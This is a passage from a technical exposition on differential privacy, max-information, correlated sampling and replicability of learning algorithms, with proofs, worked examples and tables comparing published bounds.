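
### Allowing a positive δ

The argument from McDiarmid's inequality fails when δ is above zero. An output may then have probability δ on one dataset and probability 0 on its neighbour, so changing one data point can change g by an infinite amount. An extension to approximate privacy was still worth having, because an analyst could then run quadratically more adaptively chosen tests with the same correction. Over repeated analyses of the same data, ε grows in proportion to the number of analyses under pure privacy, but only in proportion to the square root of that number under approximate privacy.

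The 2016 paper extends the bound by treating the records one at a time. For the i-th record, let Z_i be the logarithm of the factor by which the output changes the probability of that record's value, given the records before it. The sum of all the Z_i is the log-ratio that max-information has to control. The proof then has three steps:

1. Apart from a small failure probability, each Z_i lies between −6ε and 6ε.
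2. When no failure occurs, the average of Z_i given the output and the earlier records is of order ε², plus a small term that depends on δ.
3. Azuma's inequality, which extends bounds like McDiarmid's to sums whose terms may depend on earlier terms, limits how far the total can stray from those averages.

The failure probability in step 1 has two main parts. With a free parameter s, one is of order δ/s and the other of order s/ε. They balance at s = √(δε), where both are of order √(δ/ε). Over n records, this adds up to n · √(δ/ε). For ε up to 1/2 and δ below ε, the theorem gives

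k = O(nε² + n · √(δ/ε)), with β = e^(−nε²) + O(n · √(δ/ε)).

As it stands, this is no use at ε = 1/√n, where the first part of β is e^(−1), or 37%. Bun and colleagues therefore take a more flexible version from the same proof. For any t > 0 and some constants c and C,

k ≤ Cn · (ε² + √(δ/ε)) + 6tε√n, with β = e^(−t²/2) + cn · √(δ/ε).

The constants are unspecified, and the square root means δ must be very small. With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and c = 1, the last term of β is below 0.001 only if δ is below 10^(−16).

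Lampert and colleagues remove both problems. For each record, they cap at e^ε the factor by which the output can raise the probability of that record's value. The cap discards at most δ of the total probability per record, and at most nδ over all the records. They charge this loss to β and have β₀ = β − nδ left for the rest of the argument. If β₀ is positive,

k ≤ nε²/8 + ε · √(n · ln(1/β₀)/2) + c(ε) · nδ/β₀,

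where c(ε) = e^(2ε) + ε − 1 + e^√(32 · ln(1/β₀)/n). For small ε and large n, c(ε) is close to 1. The bound k ≤ nε also holds whenever β is at least nδ, since each of the n capped factors is at most e^ε.

The next table shows how δ affects the bound for n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001.

| δ | Bound on k, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 |
| 10^(−9) | 2.00 |
| 10^(−8) | 2.13 |
| 5 × 10^(−8) | 3.27 |
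| 10^(−7) | 100 |
| above 10^(−7) | none |

The last row reflects a real limit rather than a weakness of the proof, because Lampert and colleagues show that no finite bound in terms of n, ε, δ and β can exist when β is below nδ. Their counterexample resembles the algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ. Let each record be a random whole number from 1 to M, and suppose first that nδ is below 1. With probability 1 − nδ, the algorithm returns nothing. Otherwise it picks one of the n positions at random and publishes the position and the record there. It publishes any given record with probability δ, so it is (0, δ)-differentially private.

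Now consider the event that the algorithm publishes a record and the sample has that same record in that position. With the true sample, this has probability nδ. With a fresh sample, the published number matches only once in M times, so the probability is nδ/M. By the definition of max-information, k must therefore be at least

ln M + ln(1 − β/(nδ)),

which grows without limit as M does. With 10,000 records, δ = 10^(−6), β = 0.001 and nine-digit identity numbers as records, it is already 20.6 nats. For larger δ, the same algorithm with a smaller disclosure probability, still above β, gives the same conclusion.

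### Gaussian noise and Rényi privacy

Many practical algorithms add normally distributed noise, which never gives pure privacy. Their guarantee is often stated as Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of a power α of the probability ratio instead of the ratio itself. Formally, an algorithm is (α, ε)-Rényi private if, for the output distributions P and Q on any two neighbouring datasets,

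(1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] ≤ ε.

A single guarantee of this kind implies (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differential privacy for every δ. One can therefore take δ as small as one likes, and there is no lower limit on β. Lampert and colleagues prove that

k ≤ v + 2 · √(v · ln(2/β)) + ln(2/β)/(α − 1), where v = (n/8) · (ε + ln(8/β)/(α − 1))².

They also have a sharper bound for the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normal noise with standard deviation σ times the largest effect that one record can have. With L = ln(1/β) and ν = n/(4σ²),

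k ≤ (2 + √(2L) + L) · ν + (L + 2√L) · √ν.

Here 1/σ takes the place of ε, and k stays constant as n grows if σ grows like √n. For a mean, the noise is then again about as large as the sampling error.

The same paper applies its bounds to neural networks trained by DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and then adds Gaussian noise. For a network with 13.2 million parameters and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound on max-information is 757 nats. The network's error is 78.2% on the training images, and its true error is guaranteed to be at most about 84.8%. This is a poor classifier, but the guarantee is still better than the 90% error of random guessing among the ten classes. Such a large max-information bound is useful here because the error bound depends on max-information divided by n, which is 0.015. Converting to replicability requires k itself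 to be well below 1, so a bound of 757 nats would be useless for that purpose.

### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

A typical private algorithm has a constant ε, such as 0.1 or 1, which must be reduced to about 1/√n. Bun and colleagues do this without needing to know how the algorithm works. They collect a larger sample of m records, choose n at random without replacement, and run the original algorithm on those.

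This makes the algorithm more private because a changed record enters the subsample with probability only n/m. If it stays out, the change has no effect. The new algorithm is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private for

ε′ = (n/m) · (e^ε − 1) and δ′ = (n/m) · δ.

The choice of records must be random and secret. If the algorithm always used the first n records, its output would reveal as much about them as before.

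Accuracy does not change, whatever the task, because the chosen records are n independent records from the population and so the original guarantee still applies. Choosing them also takes little computing time. The algorithm does not use the other m − n records, whose only purpose is to hide which records it did use.

The number of records follows from the requirement on ε′. It has to be about c/√m, because the sample now has m records, and it is roughly nε/m. Therefore nε/m ≤ c/√m, and so

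m ≥ n²ε²/c².

The quadratic increase in sample size arises because subsampling reduces ε in proportion to 1/m, but the target also falls, in proportion to 1/√m. The ratio of ε to the target therefore falls by only a factor of √m.

For the exact count, Bun and colleagues use the flexible version of the 2016 bound. Since ε is below 1, e^ε − 1 is at most 2ε, and ε′ is at most 2nε/m. Set t = √(2 · ln(2/β)), so that e^(−t²/2) is β/2. Then limit the two parts of the bound separately:

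- Cm · ε′² is at most k/2 if ε′ ≤ √(k/(2C))/√m. A small enough δ keeps the accompanying term Cm · √(δ′/ε′) below k/2 as well.
- 6tε′√m is at most k if ε′ ≤ k/√(72 · ln(2/β) · m).

Putting 2nε/m in place of ε′ and solving for m gives

m ≥ 4ε²n² · max{ 2C/k, 72 · ln(2/β)/k² }.

The total max-information is then at most 2k. The published statement has √(72 · ln(2/β)) where this formula has 72 · ln(2/β), but the proof does not support the square root. At β = 0.001, the two expressions differ by a factor of 23. The published statement also gives the total as k instead of 2k, which affects only the constant.

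The 2026 bound lets the conversion use far fewer records. Suppose the original algorithm is purely private with ε = 0.1, and the target is a max-information of 0.1 nats with β = 0.001. The 2026 bound requires m to be about 3.8 · n², whereas the formula above requires at least 8,700 · n². If ε = 1, the 2026 bound requires m to be about 1,030 · n². Under this bound, an algorithm that needs 1,000 records would need about 3.8 million after conversion when ε = 0.1, and about a billion when ε = 1.

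Subsampling does not help with δ in the same way, because δ′ = (n/m) · δ and so mδ′ equals nδ however large m is. If nδ is above β for the original algorithm, mδ′ is above β after subsampling, and the counterexample of Lampert and colleagues shows that privacy alone can't then give a bound. The 2016 bound requires m · √(δ′/ε′) to be small, so for constant ε, k and β, δ must be at most on the order of 1/n⁴. The 2026 bound only requires δ to be a small multiple of 1/n.

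Subsampling is a general-purpose method, but some tasks do not need it. Suppose a task needs n₀ records without privacy and a/ε more with it. Setting ε = 1/√n makes the second part a√n, so a sample of order n₀ + a² is enough. If a² is no larger than n₀, the max-information guarantee increases the sample size by at most a constant factor. Estimating a coin's bias to within τ is such a task, with n₀ of order 1/τ² and a of order 1/τ. In other tasks a² is much larger than n₀, and Bun and colleagues prove that for some of them the quadratic increase in sample size is unavoidable.

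### From max-information to a simulator

Perfect generalisation also needs a simulator. The natural candidate is the algorithm's output on a fresh sample S′, averaged over all such samples. Bun and colleagues prove that if max-information is bounded, this simulator gives one-way perfect generalisation.

For each sample S, call an output y bad if it is at least e^(2k) times as likely on S as under the simulator:

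Pr[A(S) = y] ≥ e^(2k) · Pr[A(S′) = y].

Let p be the probability that the algorithm, run on a random sample S, returns an output that is bad for S. Let q be the probability that its output on an independent sample S′ is bad for S. Two inequalities connect p and q:

1. "The output is bad for the sample" is an event about an output and a sample, so the bound on max-information applies to it and gives p ≤ e^k · q + β.
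2. By definition, a bad output is at least e^(2k) times less likely under the simulator, so q ≤ e^(−2k) · p.

Together they give p ≤ e^(−k) · p + β, and therefore

p ≤ β/(1 − e^(−k)).

So bad outputs are rare on average over samples, but perfect generalisation needs a statement about nearly every individual sample. Let b = √(β/(1 − e^(−k))), so that p is at most b². By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction b of samples have a probability above b of producing a bad output. On every other sample, split a set of outputs O into its bad and its remaining members. The bad ones have total probability at most b, and each of the others is less than e^(2k) times as likely as under the simulator. Hence

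Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^(2k) · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + b.

The algorithm is therefore one-way perfectly generalising with parameters (b, 2k, b). A later corollary in the same paper leaves out the square root in b, but the proof requires it.

For k = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the parameters are about (0.10, 0.2, 0.10). In general, β should be about k³, because dividing by 1 − e^(−k), which is close to k, and taking the square root then makes b about k. Bun and colleagues sum up the whole path from privacy with a single small number ρ. An (ε, δ)-private algorithm on n independent records with

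ε = ρ/√(8n · ln(1/ρ)) and δ ≤ ε · ρ⁶/n²

is one-way perfectly generalising with all three parameters of order ρ.

The argument proves only the one-way version, because a bound on max-information still allows an output to be much less likely on the actual sample than under the simulator. For example, suppose each sample determines a code number between 1 and a million, with all codes equally likely, and the algorithm returns a uniformly random number in that range other than the sample's own code. The simulator picks uniformly from the whole range, so no output is noticeably likelier on the sample than under the simulator. But the sample's own code has probability 0 on that sample and one in a million under the simulator, so with δ = 0 the two-way definition fails for every ε.

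### The earlier bound for pure privacy

Cummings and colleagues had already connected pure privacy to the two-way definition, without max-information. They proved that an (ε, 0)-differentially private algorithm with a finite outcome space Y is perfectly generalising with parameters

(β, ε · √(2n · ln(2|Y|/β)), 0)

for every β above 0. Here β is the fraction of samples on which the guarantee may fail.

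The guarantee is stronger in form, since it limits the probability ratio in both directions and has no additive error. However, it must hold for every output on the same sample, and more outputs make it more likely that at least one has an unusual probability, which is why |Y| appears in the bound. The argument through max-information concerns only the output that the algorithm actually returns, so it does not depend on how many others are possible.

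With n = 10,000, ε = 0.001 and β = 0.001, the second parameter is 0.41 for an algorithm with two possible outputs and 0.65 for one with a million. If the output is a classification rule on 1,000 points, there are 2^1000 possible rules and the parameter rises to 3.7. Converting through max-information gives 0.37 in all three cases, but the guarantee holds in only one direction and has b = 0.08. For an infinite outcome space, the bound of Cummings and colleagues gives no guarantee.

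## How are perfect generalisation and replicability converted into each other?

A perfectly generalising algorithm has nearly the same output distribution on two typical samples, but its outputs can still differ. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and picks a uniformly random integer from 1 to a million has the same output distribution on every sample, but two independent runs agree with probability only one in a million. In the definition of replicability, both runs use the same random bits, so whether they agree depends on how the algorithm turns those bits into an output.

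Suppose an algorithm's sample is 10,000 fair coin flips, and its internal coins supply a random whole number r between 1 and a million. One version of the algorithm returns r. Another adds the number of heads in the sample to r, starting again from 1 after a million, and returns the result. Both return every number with equal probability whatever the data, so both are perfectly generalising with ε = δ = 0. When two runs share their internal coins but draw separate samples, the first version always returns the same number in both runs, while the second does so only about once in 177 tries.

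Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* that differential privacy and perfect generalisation depend only on an algorithm's output distribution for each dataset, while replicability also depends on how the algorithm uses its randomness. A perfectly generalising algorithm can therefore be made replicable without changing any of its output distributions.

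### Correlated sampling

The conversion relies on correlated sampling. One party has a probability distribution P and another has a distribution Q, both over the same finite set Y. Each wants to draw from its own distribution, without communicating, so that the two draws are usually identical. They share a random list of pairs (y, u), where y is a uniformly random element of Y and u is a random threshold between 0 and 1. The party with P returns the first y on the list for which P(y) > u, and the party with Q returns the first y for which Q(y) > u.

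Each party draws from the right distribution because all elements are equally common on the list and a pair containing y passes the test with probability P(y).

For example, suppose Y contains three outputs a, b and c, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.1.

| Output in the pair | Both accept if u is | Only one accepts if u is |
|---|---|---|
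| a | below 0.4 | between 0.4 and 0.5 (P accepts) |
| b | below 0.3 | between 0.3 and 0.4 (Q accepts) |
| c | below 0.2 | never |

The ranges in which both parties accept have total length 0.9, and those in which only one accepts have total length 0.2. The first pair accepted by either party is therefore accepted by both with probability 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, so the parties disagree with probability at most 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. The actual probability of disagreement is about 12%, because a party that rejects this pair continues reading and may still produce the same output. If the parties drew independently, they would disagree 64% of the time.

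For any two distributions at distance η, the range in which both accept has total length 1 − η and the range in which at least one accepts has total length 1 + η. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most

2η/(1 + η),

which is less than 2η and does not depend on the number of outputs.

A seemingly simpler method can fail even when P and Q are close. The parties share a single random number between 0 and 1, and each party cuts that interval into pieces as long as its probabilities and returns the output whose piece contains the number. In the example above, they disagree only 10% of the time. But suppose P is uniform on the numbers 1 to 1,000 and Q is uniform on 2 to 1,001. Their distance is only 0.001, but the piece that gives i under P gives i + 1 under Q, so the parties always disagree. With correlated sampling, they disagree at most 0.2% of the time.

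### Can shared coins do better?

*Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) explains that someone who knows both distributions can make the two outputs differ as rarely as possible by using a maximal coupling, a way of drawing them jointly so that they differ with probability exactly η. Two research teams cannot do this, since neither knows what distribution the other's sample produces. This raises the probability that their outputs differ by a factor of nearly 2 when η is small.

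Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016) prove in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* that this loss is unavoidable in general. They trace the method to Broder's 1997 work on finding similar documents and to a 2007 paper by Holenstein, who extended it from uniform distributions on sets to all finite distributions.

Their proof uses two random subsets A and B of a large set. Each subset includes every element independently with probability p = 1 − η. One party must return a uniformly random element of A, and the other a uniformly random element of B. These two distributions are at a distance of about η. Once the coins are fixed, each party is following a rule that picks one element from any subset. Because A and B are independent, a party does best by returning whichever of its own elements the other party returns most often. The best pair of rules is therefore for both parties to rank all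 the elements in the same order and return the highest-ranked one they have. They agree if the highest-ranked element in either subset belongs to both, which has probability

p²/(1 − (1 − p)²) = p/(2 − p) = (1 − η)/(1 + η).

So no method can guarantee less disagreement than 2η/(1 + η) for every pair of distributions at distance η.

For some special pairs, the parties can agree more often than they do under correlated sampling. Suppose each party has two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with exactly one in common. Correlated sampling makes them agree a third of the time, and a method by Rivest makes them agree half the time. However, Rivest's method gives the two parties different rules, whereas two runs of one algorithm must follow the same rule. With a single rule and fixed coins, the parties can agree for at most one of the three pairs of subsets, because agreeing for two would require the rule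 to return two different numbers from the same subset. Over random coins, the parties therefore agree at most a third of the time for some pair, so Rivest's improvement does not help with replicability.

### Making a perfectly generalising algorithm replicable

Let A be a (β, ε, δ)-one-way perfectly generalising algorithm with a finite outcome space. The new algorithm works out the distribution of A's output on the given sample and draws from it by correlated sampling, using the random list as its coins. Bun and colleagues prove that it is 4(β + 2ε + δ)-replicable. The proof imagines a third party that draws from the simulator Sim_D with the same list:

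1. On all but a fraction β of samples, the output distribution of A is within total variation distance 2ε + δ of Sim_D, by the two-way guarantee with ε = 0 that every one-way algorithm has.
2. On such a sample, the new algorithm and the third party disagree with probability at most 2(2ε + δ).
3. If two runs both agree with the third party, they agree with each other. When both samples are typical, the runs therefore disagree with probability at most 4(2ε + δ).
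4. At least one of the two samples is atypical with probability at most 2β.

The total is 4(2ε + δ) + 2β, which is below the stated bound. The third party exists only in the proof, so nobody has to know Sim_D to run the algorithm.

The conversion needs no extra records. On every dataset the new algorithm has exactly the same output distribution as A, so it is just as accurate. It can be slow, because it reads on average as many pairs as there are possible outputs. An infinite outcome space needs a different kind of list.

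If A is differentially private, the new algorithm is too, as long as the list stays secret. But a second team needs the list to replicate the result. Once the list is public, the output is a fixed function of the data, so publishing both the list and the output would generally destroy the privacy guarantee. The voting procedure avoids this conflict because the coins it shares between blocks can be public.

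### What the conversion from privacy costs

Converting a private algorithm to a replicable one combines the steps through max-information with correlated sampling. A max-information of k = 0.1 with β = 0.001 led to one-way perfect generalisation with parameters of about (0.10, 0.2, 0.10). The formula then gives 4 · (0.10 + 0.4 + 0.10) = 2.4, which is useless as a bound because a probability is never greater than 1.

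There is a better bound that skips one-way perfect generalisation. If max-information is bounded by k with additive error β, the probability of any event about the output and the sample is at most e^k − 1 + β higher with the true sample than with a fresh one. This limits the total variation distance between the two joint distributions, which equals the average distance between the output distribution on a sample and the simulator. Two runs with correlated sampling therefore disagree with probability at most

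4(e^k − 1 + β),

or 42% in this example.

To reach 0.01-replicability, k has to be about 0.002. For a purely private algorithm with ε = 0.1 that needs n records, subsampling achieves this with about 9,000 · n² records, according to the 2026 bound by Lampert and colleagues. Going through one-way perfect generalisation would take about 420,000 · n². Even with the better bound, the replicable version of an algorithm that needs 1,000 records would need about 9 billion.

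### Why the way back is not automatic

In the other direction, a ρ-replicable algorithm satisfies a weak form of perfect generalisation. Two runs on independent samples with the same coins return different outputs with probability at most ρ. The total variation distance between two distributions is at most the probability that draws from them differ under any coupling, so the output distributions on the two samples are, on average, within total variation distance ρ. Kalavasis and colleagues call this property TV-indistinguishability. They prove that it is equivalent to replicability, since correlated sampling turns a ρ-TV-indistinguishable algorithm into a 2ρ/(1 + ρ)-replicable one.

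This average bound corresponds to perfect generalisation with ε = 0, but the other two parameters are too large for many purposes. By Markov's inequality, the distance to the simulator exceeds δ on at most a fraction ρ/δ of samples. A small δ therefore requires an even smaller ρ. Reducing ρ multiplies the sample size by about 1/ρ², which is at least about 1/δ². With δ = 1/n, an algorithm that needed n records would need at least about n³.

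Small values of δ matter here for the same reason as in differential privacy. Bun and colleagues also need δ to be polynomially small in n to prove that replicability can require quadratically more samples than privacy. The proof would not establish this gap if the conversion multiplied the number of samples by n².

The large sample size comes from requiring ε = 0. If ε can be positive, the output probabilities may differ between samples by a small constant factor, and the sample size then grows only polynomially in log(1/δ).

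### The exponential mechanism

The construction needs a way to choose among several candidates whose scores vary somewhat from sample to sample. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced for differential privacy in 2007, does this. Suppose candidate j has score s_j, and no score changes by more than Δ between the two situations under comparison. The mechanism picks candidate j with probability proportional to

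exp(ε · s_j/(2Δ)).

Changing a candidate's score by Δ changes its weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so the probability of picking any candidate changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The mechanism also usually picks a candidate with a high score. With k candidates, the chosen score is at least 2Δ · (ln k + a)/ε below the best with probability at most e^(−a), for any a > 0.

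For privacy, Δ is the largest effect that one record can have on a score. For perfect generalisation, it has to cover the difference between two whole samples. Cummings and colleagues use this idea to build a perfectly generalising learner for any finite class H of classification rules. The learner picks a rule h with probability proportional to

exp( −ε · √n · err(h)/√(2 · ln(2|H|/β)) ),

where err(h) is the fraction of the sample that h gets wrong. The simulator uses the same formula with the true error of h in place of err(h). With probability at least 1 − β, every rule's error on the sample is within √(ln(2|H|/β)/(2n)) of its true error. This changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the sum of the weights also by at most e^(ε/2). The learner is therefore (β, ε, 0)-perfectly generalising.

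Here the candidates are the rules in H, which are known before any data arrive. For a general statistical task, we can get both the candidates and their scores by running a replicable algorithm many times and seeing which outputs are frequent.

### Building the perfectly generalising algorithm

Bun and colleagues start with an algorithm that needs n records and is (0.01, 0.01)-replicable, so at least 99% of coin strings are good, with a canonical output on at least 99% of samples. The new algorithm works as follows:

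1. Draw k strings of coins, where k is of order log(1/δ).
2. For each string, collect t blocks of n fresh records, where t is of order 1/ε² times powers of log(1/δ) and log(1/ε).
3. Run the replicable algorithm on every block with the coins for that block.
4. For each string, find the output that appears most often. This is the string's candidate, and its score is the number of blocks that returned it.
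5. Choose one of the k candidates with the exponential mechanism.

Using several strings guards against a bad one, as in the voting procedure. With δ = 10^(−6), six strings are enough to make the probability that all are bad at most δ² = 10^(−12).

Drawing several strings creates a problem because different good strings may have different canonical outputs. If the algorithm always returned the candidate with the highest score, small random differences between samples would decide which one it returned. The table below shows two runs with the same three strings and 10,000 blocks per string. The exponential mechanism uses ε = 0.5 and Δ = 50, so each candidate's weight is exp(score/200).

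| String | First run: candidate, score | Chance of being chosen | Second run: candidate, score | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v, 9,900 | 52.5% | v, 9,870 | 45.6% |
| 2 | w, 9,880 | 47.5% | w, 9,905 | 54.4% |
| 3 | x, 4,000 | below 10^(−12) | y, 3,980 | below 10^(−12) |

The output v scores highest in the first run and w scores highest in the second, so a rule that picks the highest score returns different outputs. Under the exponential mechanism, the probabilities of v and w change by a factor of at most 1.15, well within the limit of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

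The two runs will still often return different outputs, because each chooses between v and w independently at random. So although the new algorithm is perfectly generalising, it would need correlated sampling to be replicable again.

The factor 1/ε² comes from sampling error. Over t blocks, a count varies by about √t, so Δ must be of order √t, times a logarithmic factor. The mechanism may choose a candidate that scores below the best by a margin of order Δ · log(1/δ)/ε. For this margin to be a small fraction of t, t must be large compared with 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

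The total number of records is

n · O(log(1/ε)/ε²) · polylog(1/δ),

where polylog means a fixed power of the logarithm. In the published construction, k grows like log(1/δ) and t like the fourth power of log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 10^(−6) to 10^(−12) therefore multiplies the number of records by about 32. If one instead made the original algorithm more replicable, the same change would multiply the number of records by at least 10^12.

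Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Composition*, use the fact that δ can be made small with few extra samples when they combine many replicable algorithms. When several perfectly generalising algorithms are combined, their δ's add up, while the combined ε grows roughly like the square root of the sum of the squared ε's. They know of no similar improvement for TV-indistinguishability, where the standard analysis adds the errors.

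### When the candidate lists differ

The usual analysis of the exponential mechanism assumes that the candidates are the same in both runs and only their scores change. In the table, the third string's candidate is x in one run and y in the other. This can happen whenever two outputs are almost equally frequent under a bad string. No bound on the ratio of probabilities can hold for x, because the second run cannot return x from that string.

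Bun and colleagues therefore prove separately that such candidates are rarely chosen and that they hardly affect the others' chances of being chosen. For now, we fix the coin strings and suppose that at least one is good.

With high probability, the two runs' counts differ by at most Δ for all outputs and strings at once, even if there are infinitely many possible outputs. The proof uses the fact that the class of events of the form "the output equals y" has a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of only 1.

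A good string's candidate scores at least 0.9t, so the probability that the exponential mechanism chooses a candidate scoring below 0.8t is at most δ. If a candidate scores at least 0.8t in one run, it must appear in more than half of the same string's blocks in the other run, because Δ is small compared with t. It is then the most frequent output there too, so it is the string's candidate in both runs.

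The remaining candidates still contribute to the sum of the weights. Suppose x has a score of s in the first run. In the second run, x appears at least s − Δ times, so the highest-scoring output there has a score of at least s − Δ. The same argument works with the runs exchanged. A string's highest score therefore changes by at most Δ, even if the output that achieves it changes, and the sum of the weights changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), as in the usual analysis.

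For fixed strings, the output distributions on two typical samples are thus (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. But perfect generalisation concerns the algorithm's output distribution over all its coins, including those that choose the strings. The indistinguishability bound fails with probability at most 2δ² over the samples and strings together. By Markov's inequality, for all but a 2δ fraction of sample pairs, it fails for at most a δ fraction of strings. Averaging over the strings then adds at most δ to the additive error, so the algorithm is (2δ, ε, 2δ)-perfectly generalising in the two-sample form.

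Converting to the simulator form replaces the failure probability with its square root. To end with δ, the construction can target δ² from the start, which only doubles log(1/δ).

### How often the new algorithm is wrong

Bun and colleagues show that if the original algorithm fails with probability γ², the new one fails with probability at most O(δ) + γ · log(1/δ). If the original fails once in a million runs (γ² = 10^(−6)), then with six strings the γ term is about 0.6%.

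The loss comes from requiring every string to be correct on all but a fraction γ of samples, which is stronger than necessary. The mechanism almost always returns an output that appeared in at least 80% of its string's blocks. If that output is wrong, the string must give wrong outputs on more than half of all samples. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 2γ² of strings are wrong that often. With six strings, this contributes at most 12γ², or about 0.001%. The failure probability is therefore O(δ + γ² · log(1/δ)), without the square root.

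### From one-way to two-way

Together, the two conversions turn a one-way perfectly generalising algorithm into a two-way one. If the one-way algorithm's three parameters are all at most 6 × 10^(−6), correlated sampling makes it 0.0001-replicable. It is then (0.01, 0.01)-replicable, as the construction with several strings requires. That construction produces a two-way (δ, ε, δ)-perfectly generalising algorithm for any smaller δ and ε, with the same sample complexity as before. The bound on the original parameters does not depend on the new δ and ε.

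The algorithm that never returns its sample's own code number violated the two-way definition with δ = 0, because on each sample one number between 1 and a million had probability zero. After correlated sampling, every run with the same list returns the same number, unless that number is its own sample's code. In the construction with several strings, each string has many blocks with their own codes, and about one block in a million avoids the canonical number. The other blocks still return it, so no number becomes impossible just because it is the code of one block.

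Both correlated sampling and the upgrade as a whole need a finite outcome space. The construction with several strings adds no new outputs, because it always returns an output that the replicable algorithm produced on one of the blocks.

The upgrade also answers a question from Cummings and colleagues. They had proved that purely private algorithms with finite outcome spaces are perfectly generalising, and they asked whether approximate privacy has a similar connection. Suppose an (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private algorithm solves a task with n records, where ε₀ is a constant and δ₀ is a small enough inverse power of n. Subsampling and max-information give a one-way perfectly generalising algorithm with order n² records, and the upgrade makes it two-way. For a finite outcome space, the task therefore has a (δ, ε, δ)-perfectly generalising solution with

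n² · O(log(1/ε)/ε²) · polylog(1/δ)

records. This is a reduction, whereas the result for pure privacy is an implication.

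## Does the size of the outcome space matter?

The conversion from privacy to replicability requires a finite outcome space Y, but its sample count does not depend on |Y|, the number of possible outputs. An algorithm with 2^1000 possible outputs needs no more records than one with two. The count would be the same for an infinite Y, but the conversion might not exist. This is because correlated sampling begins with uniformly random elements of Y, and some infinite sets, such as the integers, have no uniform distribution.

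### Why the number of outputs drops out of the count

Private selection chooses only among outputs that received a vote. Max-information and correlated sampling compare whole distributions, and their bounds don't depend on the number of possible outputs.

The step that seems most likely to depend on |Y| is in the construction of a perfectly generalising algorithm from a replicable one, where the observed frequencies of all outputs have to be accurate at once. The usual argument adds up the chance of a large error over all the outputs, so its bound gets worse as their number grows. Bun and colleagues avoid this by relying on the VC dimension of 1 mentioned earlier. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of yes/no rules can label in every possible way, and no rule of the form "the output equals y" says yes to two different points. For t blocks, the probability that any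 observed frequency is off by γ or more is then at most

8t · e^(−γ²t/8).

With 10,000 blocks, every output's observed frequency is within 0.12 of its true probability, with probability at least 0.999, however many outputs are possible. The usual union bound over outputs limits the error to 0.03 for a million possible outputs and 0.19 for 2^1000, but it doesn't apply to an infinite set.

### Pure and Rényi privacy do pay for more outputs

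Selection can ignore outputs that received no votes only because approximate privacy has a positive δ. If an output appears in one dataset but not in its neighbour, the rule may return it with a tiny probability on the first and never on the second. This violates both pure and Rényi privacy because the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite.

Blanc and colleagues measure how many records are needed for a very easy task, in which all m records are the same unknown element x of Y and the algorithm has to return x at least half the time. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the simple selection rule described earlier discards outputs with a noisy count below about 28.6, so 29 records are enough, whatever the size of Y.

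Now suppose the algorithm is purely private, and fix any dataset S of m records. S differs from m copies of x in at most m places, so the algorithm returns x on S with probability at least e^(−mε)/2. This is true for every x in Y, and the probabilities on S add up to at most 1. Hence

m ≥ ln(|Y|/2)/ε.

The exponential mechanism, using each element's count as its score, solves the task with about 2 · ln|Y|/ε records, so this bound is tight to within a factor of about 2.

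Rényi privacy with α = 2 is less strict. If an output has probability p on one dataset, it has probability at least e^(−ε) · p² on any neighbour. Each further change squares the probability again, so after m changes it is still at least

p^(2^m) · e^(−(2^m − 1)ε).

With p = 1/2 and ε = 1, summing over all x in the same way gives 2^m ≥ (ln|Y| + 1)/(1 + ln 2). The number of records m must therefore grow at least in proportion to log log|Y|.

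| Possible outputs | Approximate privacy, δ = 10^(−6): enough | Rényi privacy, α = 2: at least | Pure privacy: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 29 | 4 | 14 |
| 2^1000 | 29 | 9 | 693 |
| infinitely many | 29 | impossible | impossible |

The Rényi and pure columns are lower bounds, so a small entry there doesn't mean that so few records would do.

A replicable algorithm can also solve this task with a number of records that does not depend on |Y|. It returns the element whose share of the records exceeds a random threshold between 1/2 and 1, or a fixed default if there is none. Over an infinite outcome space, then, replicability converts to approximate privacy but in general not to pure or Rényi privacy. For finite spaces, Blanc and colleagues adapt their voting procedure to Rényi privacy at a cost of

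n · log²(1/β) · log log|Y|/ε

records, up to smaller logarithmic factors. This is a mild penalty, since ln ln|Y| is only about 6.5 for 2^1000 outputs.

### Shared coins for infinitely many outputs

Voting works over any outcome space, and so does the guarantee that bounded max-information keeps the output distributions on two samples close. The size of the outcome space causes difficulty only in correlated sampling, which must turn close distributions into identical outputs.

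When outputs are real numbers, each single output may have probability zero, so the parties compare densities with a threshold instead of probabilities. They fix a base distribution μ on Y. The density of P at y relative to μ is how many times likelier outputs near y are under P than under μ. Bun and colleagues note that correlated sampling is possible if one number M bounds all these densities. The shared list then consists of pairs (y, u), with y drawn from μ and u uniform between 0 and M. Each party returns the first y at which its own density exceeds u. For a finite Y with the uniform base distribution, M is at most |Y| and this is essentially the original method.

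For example, an algorithm can add Laplace noise of scale 0.1 to the mean of 10,000 fair coin flips. The base distribution can be the same noise centred at 0.5. The sample mean is always within 0.5 of that centre, so no output density relative to the base distribution exceeds e^5, or about 148. A run therefore reads about 148 pairs on average, although there are infinitely many possible outputs. The total variation distance between the output distributions of two runs is at most 0.028 on average, so the runs return exactly the same real number at least 94% of the time. Random rounding achieved about the same agreement for this coin.

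### Countable data domains

Without a bound M, there is no uniform distribution for u. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem with a method from a 2019 paper by Angel and Spinka on coupling many random variables at once. The shared coins are now a Poisson process, a random scatter of points in which the average number of points in any region equals the region's volume. Each point has an output y, a height u and an arrival time t, where y follows the base distribution and u and t can be any positive numbers. Each party takes the earliest point whose height is below that party's density at y.

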